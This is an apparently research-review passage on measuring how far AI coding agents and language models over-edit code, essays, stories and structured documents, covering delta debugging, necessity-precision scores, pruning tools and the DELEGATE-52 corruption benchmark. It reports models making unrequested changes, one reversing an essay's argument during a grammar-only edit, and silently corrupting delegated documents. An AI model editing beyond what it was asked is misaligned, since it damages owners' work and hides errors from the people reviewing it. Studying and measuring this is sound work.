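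The averages ranged from 1.18 for a system called Agentless to 152 for one from the company Zai. A few very large patches can produce an extreme average. If a developer changed 2 lines and an agent changed the same 2 lines but also left behind a 300-line script, the ratio would be 151. In a set of 100 tasks, that one patch would raise the average by 1.5.

Test files and leftover scripts explain some of the difference. Luo and colleagues found such additions in 320 of Zai's 341 successful patches, and the three systems with the largest ratios also had the most patches with these additions. But five systems had no such patches, and their patches were still 18% to 98% larger on average than the developers'.

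Telling a system to make minimal edits seemed to make little difference in this study. Systems with such an instruction produced patches about 3.1 times as large as the developers', compared with 2.9 times for systems without one. The 28 systems also differed in their models and methods, which may explain why this result appears to contradict the others on prompting. Zhu and colleagues changed only the request, which is a better test of whether an instruction works. Luo and colleagues describe their result as an association, not evidence of cause.

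Systems that revised their patches repeatedly had an average ratio of 5.1, compared with 2.0 for those that did not. Revision may help an agent reach a working solution but also leave behind code from earlier attempts.

### Comparing models on the same code

Another approach is to give several models the same code and the same request, then compare their edits. A model that consistently changes more than the others is probably making changes the task didn't require. Zhong and colleagues used this method to test whether models edit their own code differently from other models' code.

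The researchers started with functions from Rust projects and had five models write new versions from descriptions, at first without seeing the original code. If a version failed, the model could look at the original, write a repair plan, and use that plan to revise its version. The researchers kept only versions that passed the tests and weren't too similar to the original. Each of the five models then made the same requested change to every remaining version.

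On the rescaled distance, where the smallest edit on each task scores 0 and the largest 1, Qwen3.5 35B averaged 0.24 on its own code and between 0.27 and 0.38 on the other models' code. GPT-OSS 20B and Olmo3.1 32B also made their smallest edits on their own code. The two exceptions among the 16 pairings both came from Olmo3 7B, which changed code by Olmo3.1 32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 less than its own.

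Haiku 4.5, the only closed model in the study, did not show this tendency. It averaged 0.32 on its own code and between 0.27 and 0.33 on the rest. If it made no difference who wrote the code, about one in 16 tests would be statistically significant, but the open-weight models produced seven significant results. That supports a real effect for those models, but not for language models in general.

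The comparison included edits whether or not they passed the tests, so some of the extra change may have come from failed attempts instead of unwanted style changes. The method also does not measure how much change was necessary. If all five models rewrote a function that needed one new line, the smallest rewrite would still score 0. The researchers used the size of the developer's edit only later, when they trained a model to make smaller changes.

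### When the reference is the wrong size

A bug can have several small fixes. In `total`, replacing `p < limit` with `p < limit + 1` works as well as the minimal fix if the limit is also a whole number of cents. It changes two tokens instead of one, which gives an excess of 0.04, but few reviewers would call that over-editing.

Alternative fixes can affect precision and recall too. About 20% of the bug fixes that *Precise Debugging Benchmark* missed in passing patches were for bugs with more than one minimal fix. Recording several acceptable fixes for each bug would help, because a patch could then be compared with the closest one, but someone would have to find and check those fixes.

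Undoing a planted bug is not always the smallest fix either. When Zhu and colleagues tested models they had trained in four ways, 8.5% of the correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference fix. In these cases, there may have been a shorter fix, or the tests may have missed one of two planted faults. The researchers checked that each faulty function failed its tests, but this doesn't guarantee that both faults in a function had to be repaired for the tests to pass.

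Developers' patches, by contrast, often contain more than the fix. While preparing training data, Luo and colleagues had a language model judge 11,821 developer patches from SWE-bench. It classified only 4,109, about 35%, as concise. The strict standard ruled out even comments that explained the fix, so the other 65% did not necessarily contain useless code. Luo and colleagues treat developers' patches only as a relative point of comparison.

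An oversized reference makes over-editing look smaller. Suppose the developer who corrected `total` had also renamed the variable, so that the rename became the reference:

| Patch | Excess over the minimal fix | Excess over the rename |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal fix | 0 | −0.20 |
| Hidden change | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Rename | 0.20 | 0 |
| Rewrite | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The hidden change now has a negative excess, as if it had done less than the task required. The effect on fix_p is larger. The rename changes four lines, so the minimal fix, the hidden change and the rename would all pass a limit of p = 1. With a limit of p = 1.25, the rewrite would pass too.

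A score near 0 against developers' patches can therefore mean that an agent made only the necessary changes, or that it added about as much as the developers did. Additions of the same size may also differ in kind, since a developer who tidies up a neighbouring function may know that the team wants it done, while an agent may be guessing.

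## Removing each part of a patch to see whether it was needed

We can check whether each part of an agent's patch was needed by undoing that part, leaving the rest in place and rerunning the tests. If they still pass, the part was unneeded, as far as the tests can show. This method requires tests but no reference patch, so a valid fix doesn't score worse just because it differs from the developer's.

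### Delta debugging

The idea comes from *delta debugging*, a technique for finding which of many changes broke a program. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, used it when a new release of the debugger GDB stopped working with his graphical interface. The two releases differed in 178,000 lines. His tool grouped these into 8,721 blocks, applied different combinations to the old release and tested the results. After 470 tests and 48 hours, it had narrowed the problem to one line, where "arguments" had become "argument list", which his interface could not read.

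Most of the early combinations gave no usable result, often because blocks depended on missing ones. Grouping related blocks, such as those in the same file or using the same names, cut the search to 289 tests and 20 hours.

Zeller and Hildebrandt used the same approach in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002) to shrink inputs that make a program fail. They reduced 896 lines of HTML that crashed the Mozilla browser to the single tag `<SELECT>`.

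The procedure looks for a smaller version of the patch that still passes the tests. It splits the patch in two and tries each half alone. If neither half passes, it splits the patch into smaller pieces and tries each piece alone and then the patch without that piece. Whenever a smaller version passes, the search continues from that version. It stops when removing any single remaining part makes the tests fail.

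Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* gives a limit of at most n² + 3n tests for this search when a patch has n parts, which is 10,300 tests for 100 parts. If only one of the 100 parts matters, and every combination that includes it passes, the search needs fewer than 14 tests.

### What "minimal" can mean

The result of this search is *1-minimal*, which means that the patch fails the oracle if any single part is removed. A smaller patch may still work. In the rename of `total`, for example, each of the four changed lines can be treated as a part. Restoring the old comparison gives the wrong total. Restoring any one of the other three lines causes an error, because some lines then use `s` and others use `subtotal`. The rename is therefore 1-minimal, but restoring those three lines together leaves the minimal fix, which passes.

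Zeller and Hildebrandt call a result *n-minimal* if no combination of up to n parts can be removed. The rename is 2-minimal but not 3-minimal.

The *global minimum* is the smallest combination of parts that works. Finding it can require testing every combination, and a patch with 30 parts has more than a billion. Wilkerson's documentation for Delta, a tool that shrinks files, warns that it can easily get stuck at a 1-minimal result that is not the smallest.

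This search also considers only parts already in the patch. No combination of the rewrite's changes gives the minimal fix, because the rewrite doesn't contain the line `if p <= limit:`. Goel and colleagues use "global minimum" more broadly, to mean the smallest of all patches the oracle would accept, and consider it infeasible to find in a whole repository.

They distinguish both 1-minimality and the global minimum from the *semantic minimum*, the smallest change to a program's meaning that satisfies a specification. A constraint solver can search for such a change, but few projects have a specification beyond their tests. If we used the single test for `total` as the specification, we could satisfy it by replacing `return s` with `return 1500`. This edit changes one token, as the minimal fix does, but returns the wrong total for almost every other basket.

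### How Delta Residue Attribution works

Goel and colleagues based a measure on 1-minimality. Their method, *Delta Residue Attribution* (DRA), takes an agent's *trajectory*, the record of its actions during a task, and replays the edits to find which step produced each line of the final patch.

It then divides the patch into *units*. A unit is either a block of neighbouring changed lines in one file or a whole new or deleted file. Two blocks separated by only one unchanged line count as a single unit. Zeller's tool divided the GDB changes in much the same way, with at least two unchanged lines between blocks.

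DRA reverts each unit separately, reruns the benchmark's tests and calculates the *necessity precision* (NP):

```
NP = units whose removal makes the tests fail / all units
```

A patch has an NP of 1 exactly when it is 1-minimal. A unit also counts as needed if reverting it leaves code that doesn't parse.

The paper illustrates this with a function called `parse_date`, which should return `None` for an empty string but raises an error instead. An imaginary agent submits a patch with four units:

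| Unit | Tests after reverting it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check the input's type | Pass | Unneeded |
| Return `None` for an empty string | Fail | Needed |
| Rename a local variable | Pass | Unneeded |
| Write a debugging message to a log | Pass | Unneeded |

The NP is 1/4. The trajectory shows that the agent added the type check and the log message while investigating the bug, and renamed the variable while tidying up at the end.

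The main score, which we call *code NP*, leaves out tests, documentation, configuration files, comments and formatting. SWE-bench resets test files before it grades a patch, so reverting an agent's own tests cannot change the grade.

### Why all four patches to `total` score 1

Under DRA's rule, each patch to `total` forms a single unit. The minimal fix changes one line, the hidden change alters two neighbouring lines, and the rewrite replaces the whole body. The rename leaves the line `for p in prices:` unchanged, but one unchanged line is not enough to separate two units. Reverting a patch's only unit restores the original function, which fails the test, so all four patches have an NP of 1, including the one that miscounts refunds.

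The next table shows what happens if each changed line is a separate part. The rewrite has five deleted lines and one added line.

| Patch | NP by DRA's units | NP by lines |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal fix | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Hidden change | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| Rename | 1/1 | 4/4 |
| Rewrite | 1/1 | 5/6 |

Splitting a patch into smaller parts shows that the call to `abs` is unnecessary, because the corrected comparison passes the test without it. It doesn't help with the rename, whose extra changes can only be removed together. In the rewrite, the deletion of `s = 0` is the only change that can be undone on its own. Restoring any other old line, or removing the new one, gives a function that doesn't parse or fails the test.

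Goel and colleagues had planned to use smaller units based on statements in the syntax tree, and to link units that depended on each other. They chose blocks of lines instead because these work in any programming language and are easy to revert exactly.

In their study, single-unit patches made up 50% of developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified, 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 39% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Leaving them out lowered the developers' average code NP from 0.864 to 0.729 and the agents' average from 0.887 to about 0.75, but it hardly changed the ranking of the models (Spearman correlation 0.97). The size of the units therefore matters more for interpreting a score than for comparing these models, unless a model learns to put unrelated changes in the same block.

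Reverting units one at a time can also give the wrong answer when they depend on each other. If an agent adds an unnecessary function and a call to it elsewhere, removing only the function would break the call, so the function would count as needed. Conversely, if an agent adds two checks that each prevent the same error, both would count as unneeded, although the program needs one of them.

### Agents compared with developers

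The study covers 7,660 trajectories in which an agent solved its task, using 18 models in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Of these, 6,728 are from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. Goel and colleagues also graded developers' patches the same way.

On SWE-bench Verified, agents changed a median of 2.33 times as many lines as developers. This ratio fell to 1.09 when test files were excluded and to 0.86 when only code units were counted, so most of the difference in size came from material other than code.

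The study counts all test edits and all unneeded units as "extra edits". Of these, 61% were in test files, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and 5% were comments and formatting. To see whether the tests were useful, the researchers put 1,962 small artificial bugs into the patched code for 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46% and the benchmark's tests caught 77%. The agents' tests also caught some bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, about 5% of the total. Many of these extra edits are therefore probably worth keeping.

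Agents' code was also slightly more necessary than developers' code by this measure, with an average code NP of 0.887 compared with 0.864. Eleven models scored significantly higher than developers, four showed no significant difference, and three scored lower. The table includes some of these models.

| Author of the patch | Tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified | Code NP on SWE-bench Verified | Code NP on DeepSWE |
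|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | 0.798 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 76.4% | 0.929 | 0.821 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 0.790 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.4% | 0.897 | 0.822 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.889 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 0.765 | 0.748 |
| Developers | – | 0.864 | 0.785 |

The three low-scoring models were all versions of Gemini Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solved about the same share of tasks, but Gemini left an average of 1.23 unneeded code units per task and Sonnet left 0.34.

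Across all 18 models, the number of tasks a model solved on SWE-bench Verified was almost unrelated to its code NP (Spearman correlation −0.10). On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Most of DeepSWE's tasks ask for new features, and code made up 58% of the extra edits there. The agents' average code NP was 0.797, close to the developers' 0.785.

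Scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because some test suites check much less of the code than others. In a smaller comparison on SWE-bench Pro, developers' patches had a code NP of only about 0.5, probably because the tests didn't exercise the rest of the code, rather than because half of it was useless. Two models scored about 0.6 on the same tasks, which is hard to interpret when the baseline is so low.

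### How a stricter oracle reverses the comparison

The same problem affects the main result, because the tests also missed some useful work in developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified. To examine the units that the tests marked as unneeded, Goel and colleagues used *behavioural probes*, modelled on PatchDiff. Given the issue and the unit, a language model wrote short scripts that called the changed code. The researchers ran these scripts on the complete patch, the patch without the unit, and the developer's version.

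They probed 3,559 agent code units that the tests had marked as unneeded. Reverting the unit changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases, for example by making it raise an error on an unusual input. The units fell into these groups:

- For 35.5%, the developer's version behaved like the agent's complete patch. These units probably did useful work that the tests had missed.
- For 44.6%, the developer's version behaved like the patch without the unit, so the agent had probably made an unrequested change.
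- For about 8%, the evidence was mixed or the developer's version matched neither.
- For 11.5%, the probes found no difference. These units included redundant checks.

The researchers then used a stricter oracle, which counts a unit as needed if removing it makes the tests fail or if the unit changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. They also tried counting a unit as needed if it changed behaviour at all. The table shows how the average code NP depends on the choice of oracle.

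| When a unit counts as needed | Agents | Developers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour as the developer's patch does | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

Under the second rule, 12 models scored significantly below developers and none scored above. Among patches with at least two code units, the difference grew to −11 points.

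However, the second rule favours developers. If part of a developer's patch changes behaviour, that change automatically matches the developer's patch. Under this rule, all 363 of the developers' units that changed behaviour but weren't needed by the tests therefore counted as needed, compared with only 1,263 of the agents' 3,151. An agent gets no credit for useful behaviour that the developer left out, such as a sensible response to an unusual input.

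The third rule treats both sides alike, but it also counts harmful changes as needed. If we applied it to the hidden change line by line, the call to `abs` would count as needed because it changes the total for baskets with refunds. The second rule, using the minimal fix as the developer's version, would correctly mark the call as unneeded.

So these results don't establish whether agents or developers write more unnecessary code, but they show that much of the agents' apparently unneeded code has effects a reviewer would have to consider. The 89% figure depends somewhat on which model writes the probes. On 388 units that two models both probed, GPT-6.1 Sol's probes detected changes in 89% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 81%.

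Zeller found a similar effect when shrinking inputs that crashed Unix programs. An input for FLEX shrank to 2,121 characters when any crash counted, but only to 6,749 when the crash had to happen at the same point in the program. With a very strict oracle, almost every part of a patch would count as necessary, because even a trivial edit changes the program's execution in some way.

### Removing unneeded code automatically

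If tests can identify unneeded units, a tool could remove them before anyone reviews the patch. But an agent at work doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests, so Goel and colleagues tried several methods that use only what would be available at the time. They graded the results with the stricter oracle.

In one method, a model reviewed its own patch, or sometimes a closely related model's, with instructions to drop every block it could not justify. Another method reverted units one at a time, leaving each unit out if the agent's own tests still passed. A variant also ran the project's existing tests. In the table, precision is the share of removed units that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded units that the method removed.

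| Method | Precision | Recall | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews the patch | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Agent's own tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Agent's tests and existing tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
| Remove only what both the model and all these tests would remove | 67.7% | 27.1% | 98.3% |

Test-based pruning raised the average code NP from 0.936 to 0.975, but more than half of the units it removed were needed. Most of these needed units implemented behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the existing tests checked. Luo and colleagues point out that shrinking a patch cannot be treated as simple text compression when tests are weak.

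The 89.1% survival rate also makes pruning look safer than it was. The method could be used on only 2,495 patches, mostly because the other trajectories contained no suitable test command. It always kept a patch's only code unit, so pruning could not break the 1,468 patches that had just one. About a quarter of the remaining 1,027 stopped working.

*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) had more success by following the order in which the agent made its edits. It first tries to remove everything the agent wrote between two test runs, then all the edits to one file, and finally single edits. It accepts a removal only if the agent's tests still pass and the patch gets shorter.

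In one Linux kernel repair, an agent changed 21 lines over three attempts. Only three of those lines were necessary, and they matched the human fix. Across four agents, TRIM removed between 17.9% and 32.9% of the changed lines in kernel patches. On one agent's patches, delta debugging on blocks of lines removed about as much as TRIM but needed twice as many tests, which matters because each kernel test takes about 30 minutes.

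On SWE-bench Verified, 327 of 330 patches still passed the hidden tests after TRIM processed them, and 18 became identical to the developer's patch. TRIM shortened only 93 of the 330, so about 3% of the patches it changed stopped passing. The rate for DRA's pruning was roughly one in four, but Mathai and colleagues ran only the hidden tests for the requested fix, while Goel and colleagues also ran the benchmark's regression tests, which can detect damage to other features.

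Mathai and colleagues also had language models shorten the kernel patches directly. Gemini 3 Flash removed at most 13.4% of the changed lines, and between 3.8% and 44.9% of its attempts were invalid, depending on the agent and the instructions. Some brought the bug back, and others made the patch longer. The models in the other study broke far fewer patches, probably because they could only choose which blocks to drop, not rewrite the code.

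The two studies disagree about where unneeded code comes from. Mathai and colleagues attribute it to leftovers from the agent's search for a solution. Goel and colleagues found that only 154 of 3,987 unneeded code units (4%) came from steps the agent spent exploring, reproducing or investigating a bug. Another 83% came from steps in which the agent wrote the fix, and 11% came from later revisions.

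Part of the disagreement may be about labels. If an agent tries a fix that fails and leaves it in place, Mathai and colleagues would call it a leftover from the search, but DRA might label the step that wrote it as a fix. The kernel repairs also often took several attempts, while revisions were rare in the Copilot trajectories. Stopping an agent as soon as its own tests passed raised code NP only from 0.700 to 0.710, and most of the unneeded code was already in the patch by then.

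TRIM cannot remove part of a single edit. If an agent made the hidden change to `total` in one edit, TRIM would have to keep the call to `abs` or lose the correction as well. Smaller parts would allow more pruning, but could also leave strange code behind. For example, a tool that tried combinations of lines could reduce the rewrite from six changed lines to two by restoring most of the old loop:

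```python
def total(prices, limit):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p < limit:
            s = s + p
    return sum(p for p in prices if p <= limit)
```

This version passes the test and has a smaller diff than the rewrite. But the function now calculates a total in the loop, never uses it, and calculates another in the last line.

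## Measuring changes to prose and other documents

An agent can over-edit an essay, a contract or a company policy just as it can over-edit code. With code, we can undo one part of an edit, then compile the program and run its tests to check whether that part was needed. Prose has no equivalent automatic check, because no program can determine with the same certainty whether a paragraph still means what its writer meant.

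Suppose a shop's returns policy contains the sentence "Customers may return opened items within 30 days." An agent could change it in any of these ways:

- *Negation*: "Customers may not return opened items within 30 days."
- *Added condition*: "Customers with a receipt may return opened items within 30 days."
- *Paraphrase*: "Customers have 30 days to return anything they have opened."

Edit distance works on words as it does on tokens. It is 1 for the negation, 3 for the added condition and 9 for the paraphrase. The paraphrase shares five words with the original, but most of them are in a different order, and edit distance doesn't count moved words as matches. The paraphrase therefore has the largest distance even though it leaves the policy unchanged, while the negation, which reverses the policy, has the smallest. The distance is still a reasonable estimate of how much text the policy's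 owner would have to reread.

### Sorting edits by type

Researchers who build grammar checkers often label edits as well as counting them. The standard tool for English is ERRANT, which Christopher Bryant, Mariano Felice and Ted Briscoe introduced in 2017. It aligns the words of an original sentence with those of a corrected one, using a form of edit distance adjusted to favour pairs of related words, such as "explain" and "explained". It then lists the edits and labels each by whether a word was missing, unnecessary or replaced, and by one of 25 categories, such as spelling, preposition or verb tense.

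To score a grammar checker, researchers calculate its precision (P) and recall (R), treating a human corrector's edits as the right ones. The usual score, F0.5, gives more weight to precision, since a wrong correction can do more harm than a missed one:

```
F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)
```

Suppose the human made five corrections. A checker that makes four of them and no other changes scores 0.95, but if it also makes six other changes, it scores 0.44.

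ERRANT classifies edits by their grammar rather than their consequences. It would label the "not" added to the returns policy as one missing word, much as it would label an added "the". The harmless paraphrase would produce a longer list of edits.

The score also depends on the human corrector's aim. A *minimal edit* makes a sentence grammatical with as few changes as possible, while a *fluency edit* makes it sound natural. For "He said me that the film was very boring for him", a minimal edit replaces "said" with "told". A fluency edit might give "He told me he found the film very boring." Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues argued in 2016 that grammar correction should aim for fluency, but a fluent correction scores badly against a reference that contains only minimal edits. The appropriate reference depends on what the writer asked for.

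Minimal edits should also preserve more of the writer's own habits. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) tests this with texts by learners of English. It compares how well a program can identify each writer's first language from the original texts, from minimal corrections and from free paraphrases by a language model.

A taxonomy from research on how people revise comes closer to capturing changes in meaning. In 1981 Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte divided revisions into *surface changes*, such as spelling corrections and faithful paraphrases, which don't change the information in a text, and *text-base changes*, which add or remove information. Text-base changes are either *microstructure* changes, which affect details, or *macrostructure* changes, which would alter a summary of the whole text.

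A person compares the two drafts and labels each change. This works well for the returns policy, because the paraphrase is a surface change and the negation is a text-base change. The distinction between microstructure and macrostructure is less helpful. A summary of a 40-page staff handbook might not mention returns, so the negation would count as a microstructure change even though it could cost customers a lot of money. Labelling by hand is also slow, and two readers may disagree about whether a paraphrase is faithful.

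### Comparing meaning automatically

One automatic method uses *embeddings*. A neural network turns each version of a text into a long list of numbers, after training that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is *cosine similarity*:

```
similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)
```

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. A paraphrase can get a high similarity even if it shares few words with the original. But an embedding mostly reflects a text's topic, and the policy and its negation have the same topic and nearly the same words, so the negation could easily get a higher similarity than the paraphrase.

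A more exact method is the *entailment check*, in which a model receives two statements and estimates whether the second must be true if the first is, must be false, or could be either. Running the check in both directions tests whether two versions mean the same thing. If only the old version entails the new one, the edit dropped or weakened a claim, and if only the new version entails the old one, the edit added or strengthened one.

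The table gives the answers that a careful reader would probably give for the returns policy.

| Edit | Word distance | Type of change | Old entails new | New entails old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1 | Text-base | No | No |
| Added condition | 3 | Text-base | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | 9 | Surface | Yes | Yes |

The added condition shows why it helps to check entailment in both directions. If all customers may return opened items, then customers with a receipt may too, so checking only whether the original entails the revision would find nothing wrong. The reverse check fails because customers without a receipt have lost that right.

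Models don't always match a careful reader's judgements of entailment. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen showed that the entailment models of the time relied heavily on shared words. Such a model could classify "The doctor paid the actor" as entailing "The actor paid the doctor". Current language models are much better at this, but even a perfect entailment check would miss changes of tone. "I'm absolutely broken" and "I am absolutely broken" entail each other, but a writer might feel that only one sounds right.

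### How language models change a writer's text

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' edits with the writers' own. It used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. Each student had written a draft and revised it after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three small commercial models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only the grammar.

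When told to make only minimal edits, the models still increased adjective use by 40% to 87% and reduced pronoun use by 31% to 56%. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. When told to make a general revision, the models increased adjective use by 57% to 90% and reduced pronoun use by 40% to 60%, so asking for minimal edits made little difference.

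In one essay, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit has a word distance of 3, but it reverses the comparison and makes the argument incoherent, because the sentence still concludes that America is not ready for self-driving cars.

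The expert's comments may explain some of the extra changes, since it is hard to address a comment about a weak argument by only correcting grammar. But they are unlikely to explain all of them, because emotional language increased even more when the models worked without the comments.

People may not object to such changes. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay, some with access to a language model. Those who relied on it heavily said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without AI.

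*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) used 13 markers, such as contractions, word length and commas, to measure how GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the style of 300 personal stories. When the prompt asked for an improved story with the same meaning, the models' versions had 31% fewer contractions, 9% fewer first-person pronouns and 67% more commas than the originals. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

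Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of these effects by only 32%. But that prompt still asked for an improved story, so the result doesn't show what the models would do if asked only to correct mistakes.

The rewritten stories also became hard to match to their originals. A program compared the style of each rewrite with all 300 originals and picked the closest match. It picked the right original for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, but for fewer than 2% of Claude's and Gemini's. Random guessing would have been right about 0.3% of the time.

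The two studies used the same family of embeddings but reached opposite conclusions about whether the models changed the meaning. Van Nuenen found an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between the original stories and the rewrites, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and concluded that the models had mainly changed the style. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' edits moved essays much further in embedding space than the students' own revisions did, and concluded that the models had changed the meaning.

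The disagreement comes largely from the choice of baseline. Almost any rewrite of a story will be closer to the original than a random text is, so a similarity of 0.85 is weak evidence that the meaning survived. A writer's own revision is a better standard for judging over-editing. But an embedding can shift because the tone changed, so a large shift doesn't prove that the meaning changed. Changes that a reader can inspect, such as the reversed comparison, are better evidence. Some of the changes to the personal stories also seem to go beyond style. The models used fewer words like "because", and removing one can remove the writer's explanation of why something happened.

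### Comparing parsed content

Many working documents, such as ledgers, calendars and musical scores, fall between prose and code. They have no tests, but they follow rules that let a program extract their contents. Comparing those contents is often more informative than comparing the text. In a ledger, changing 450.00 to 45.00 deletes one character but makes the accounts wrong, while reordering the entries changes a lot of text but doesn't change the balance.

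The difference can be even larger in music. LilyPond, a text format for scores, has a mode in which each note's octave depends on the note before it. Adding one apostrophe to a note raises it and all the notes that follow by an octave. Converting the same tune to fixed octaves changes much of the text but not the sound. A program that works out the pitches would report many changed notes after the apostrophe is added and none after the conversion.

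Such a comparison covers only what the parser extracts. If an agent replaces a spreadsheet formula with its current result, the cell shows the same number but no longer updates. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit documents, calls this kind of damage "destructive editing". It found that agents often made edits that looked plausible locally but broke formulas, styles, heading levels or other parts of the file.

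A high average score can hide a fault of this kind. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which tests whether agents preserve the rest of an Office file, reports a score out of 100 and the result of a strict pass-or-fail check. On each of the first four easy tasks, the agent Codex scored 90 but failed the strict check.

### DELEGATE-52

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, used parsed content to measure how intact documents remain after a long series of edits. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 *work environments* across 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes, subtitles and textile patterns. Each environment has a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, a set of editing tasks and some related files that the tasks don't require.

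Each task consists of an instruction and its reverse. In one example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges the files into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original, so the researchers don't need a reference answer for the split files. When an edit would lose information, such as the original order of the sections, the model has to record it in an extra file.

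These round trips can be chained because each is supposed to end where it started. The main experiment used ten in a row (20 interactions), alternating between different tasks. Any damage from one round trip carried over to the next.

To score the result, a program for each domain parses the original and final documents and gives their similarity as a number from 0 to 1. For a recipe, the formula is:

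```
similarity = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips
```

Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score considerably, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g or reordering the ingredients doesn't affect it. Each program was also tested on documents with missing content. If K of a document's N blocks were removed, the score had to be no higher than 1 − K/N.

The table shows the average scores of six of the 19 models, as percentages.

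| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models, which were frontier models at the time, lost an average of 25% of the content by this measure. The average loss for all 19 models was about 50%. A short test would not have revealed the whole problem, because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were nearly 16 points apart after 20.

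Results varied greatly by domain. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models kept at least 98% of the content, the level at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, structured files than on documents with a lot of prose.

Most of the loss came from a few serious failures, although an even loss of 3% per round trip would have been enough to leave about 74% after ten. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for at least 80% of the total loss for every model. At least one such failure occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's. An owner could therefore check a few edits, find them perfect, and still end up with a badly damaged document.

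The researchers also separated missing content from altered content, in the domains where they could count items such as ledger entries:

```
deletion   = 1 - share of the original number of items still present
corruption = share still present - similarity
```

If 18 of a ledger's 20 entries remain and the similarity is 0.75, the loss is 0.25, of which 0.10 is deletion and 0.15 is corruption. Deletion explained at least 70% of the loss for weak models such as GPT-4o, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The better models' mistakes may therefore be harder to notice, because a document's owner is more likely to spot that it has shrunk than that some of its numbers are wrong.

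Four GPT models lost an average of 6 more points when they had tools to read and write files and run code. The models could have used code to change only the necessary lines, but they often wrote out whole files, which can introduce changes anywhere in the file. Longer documents were also damaged more. In a test of GPT-5.4 on five domains, the final score was 91.4% for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% for documents of about 10,000.

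### Whether a general measure would do

Writing a parser for each of 52 domains is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues tested whether a general measure could replace the parsers. They scored 9,851 reconstructed documents with edit distance, embeddings, language-model judges and other methods. They separately analysed documents whose length was within 20% of the original, since any measure can detect that half a document is missing.

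On those harder cases, GPT-5.4 as a judge did best, but its Spearman correlation with the parsed scores was only 0.47, compared with about 0.4 for edit distance. Edit distance often penalised harmless changes to the text too heavily, while embeddings and model judges often gave too high a score to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The comparison treats the parsed scores as correct, so it shows that general measures are poor substitutes for them but can't show that the parsers are always right.

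### What a round trip leaves out

A round trip measures preservation, not whether the model did the task well. A model that ignored both instructions would return the original document and get a perfect score. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge 12,409 editing steps. It found that models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of steps, but only part of it in 16.7%. These partial attempts may have made the reverse step easier and the scores somewhat too high.

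The method also can't show which of the two steps caused an error, and it excludes edits that have no exact reverse, such as improving the style of a paragraph. It therefore detects damage to a ledger better than it detects the changes in voice that the studies of essays and stories found.

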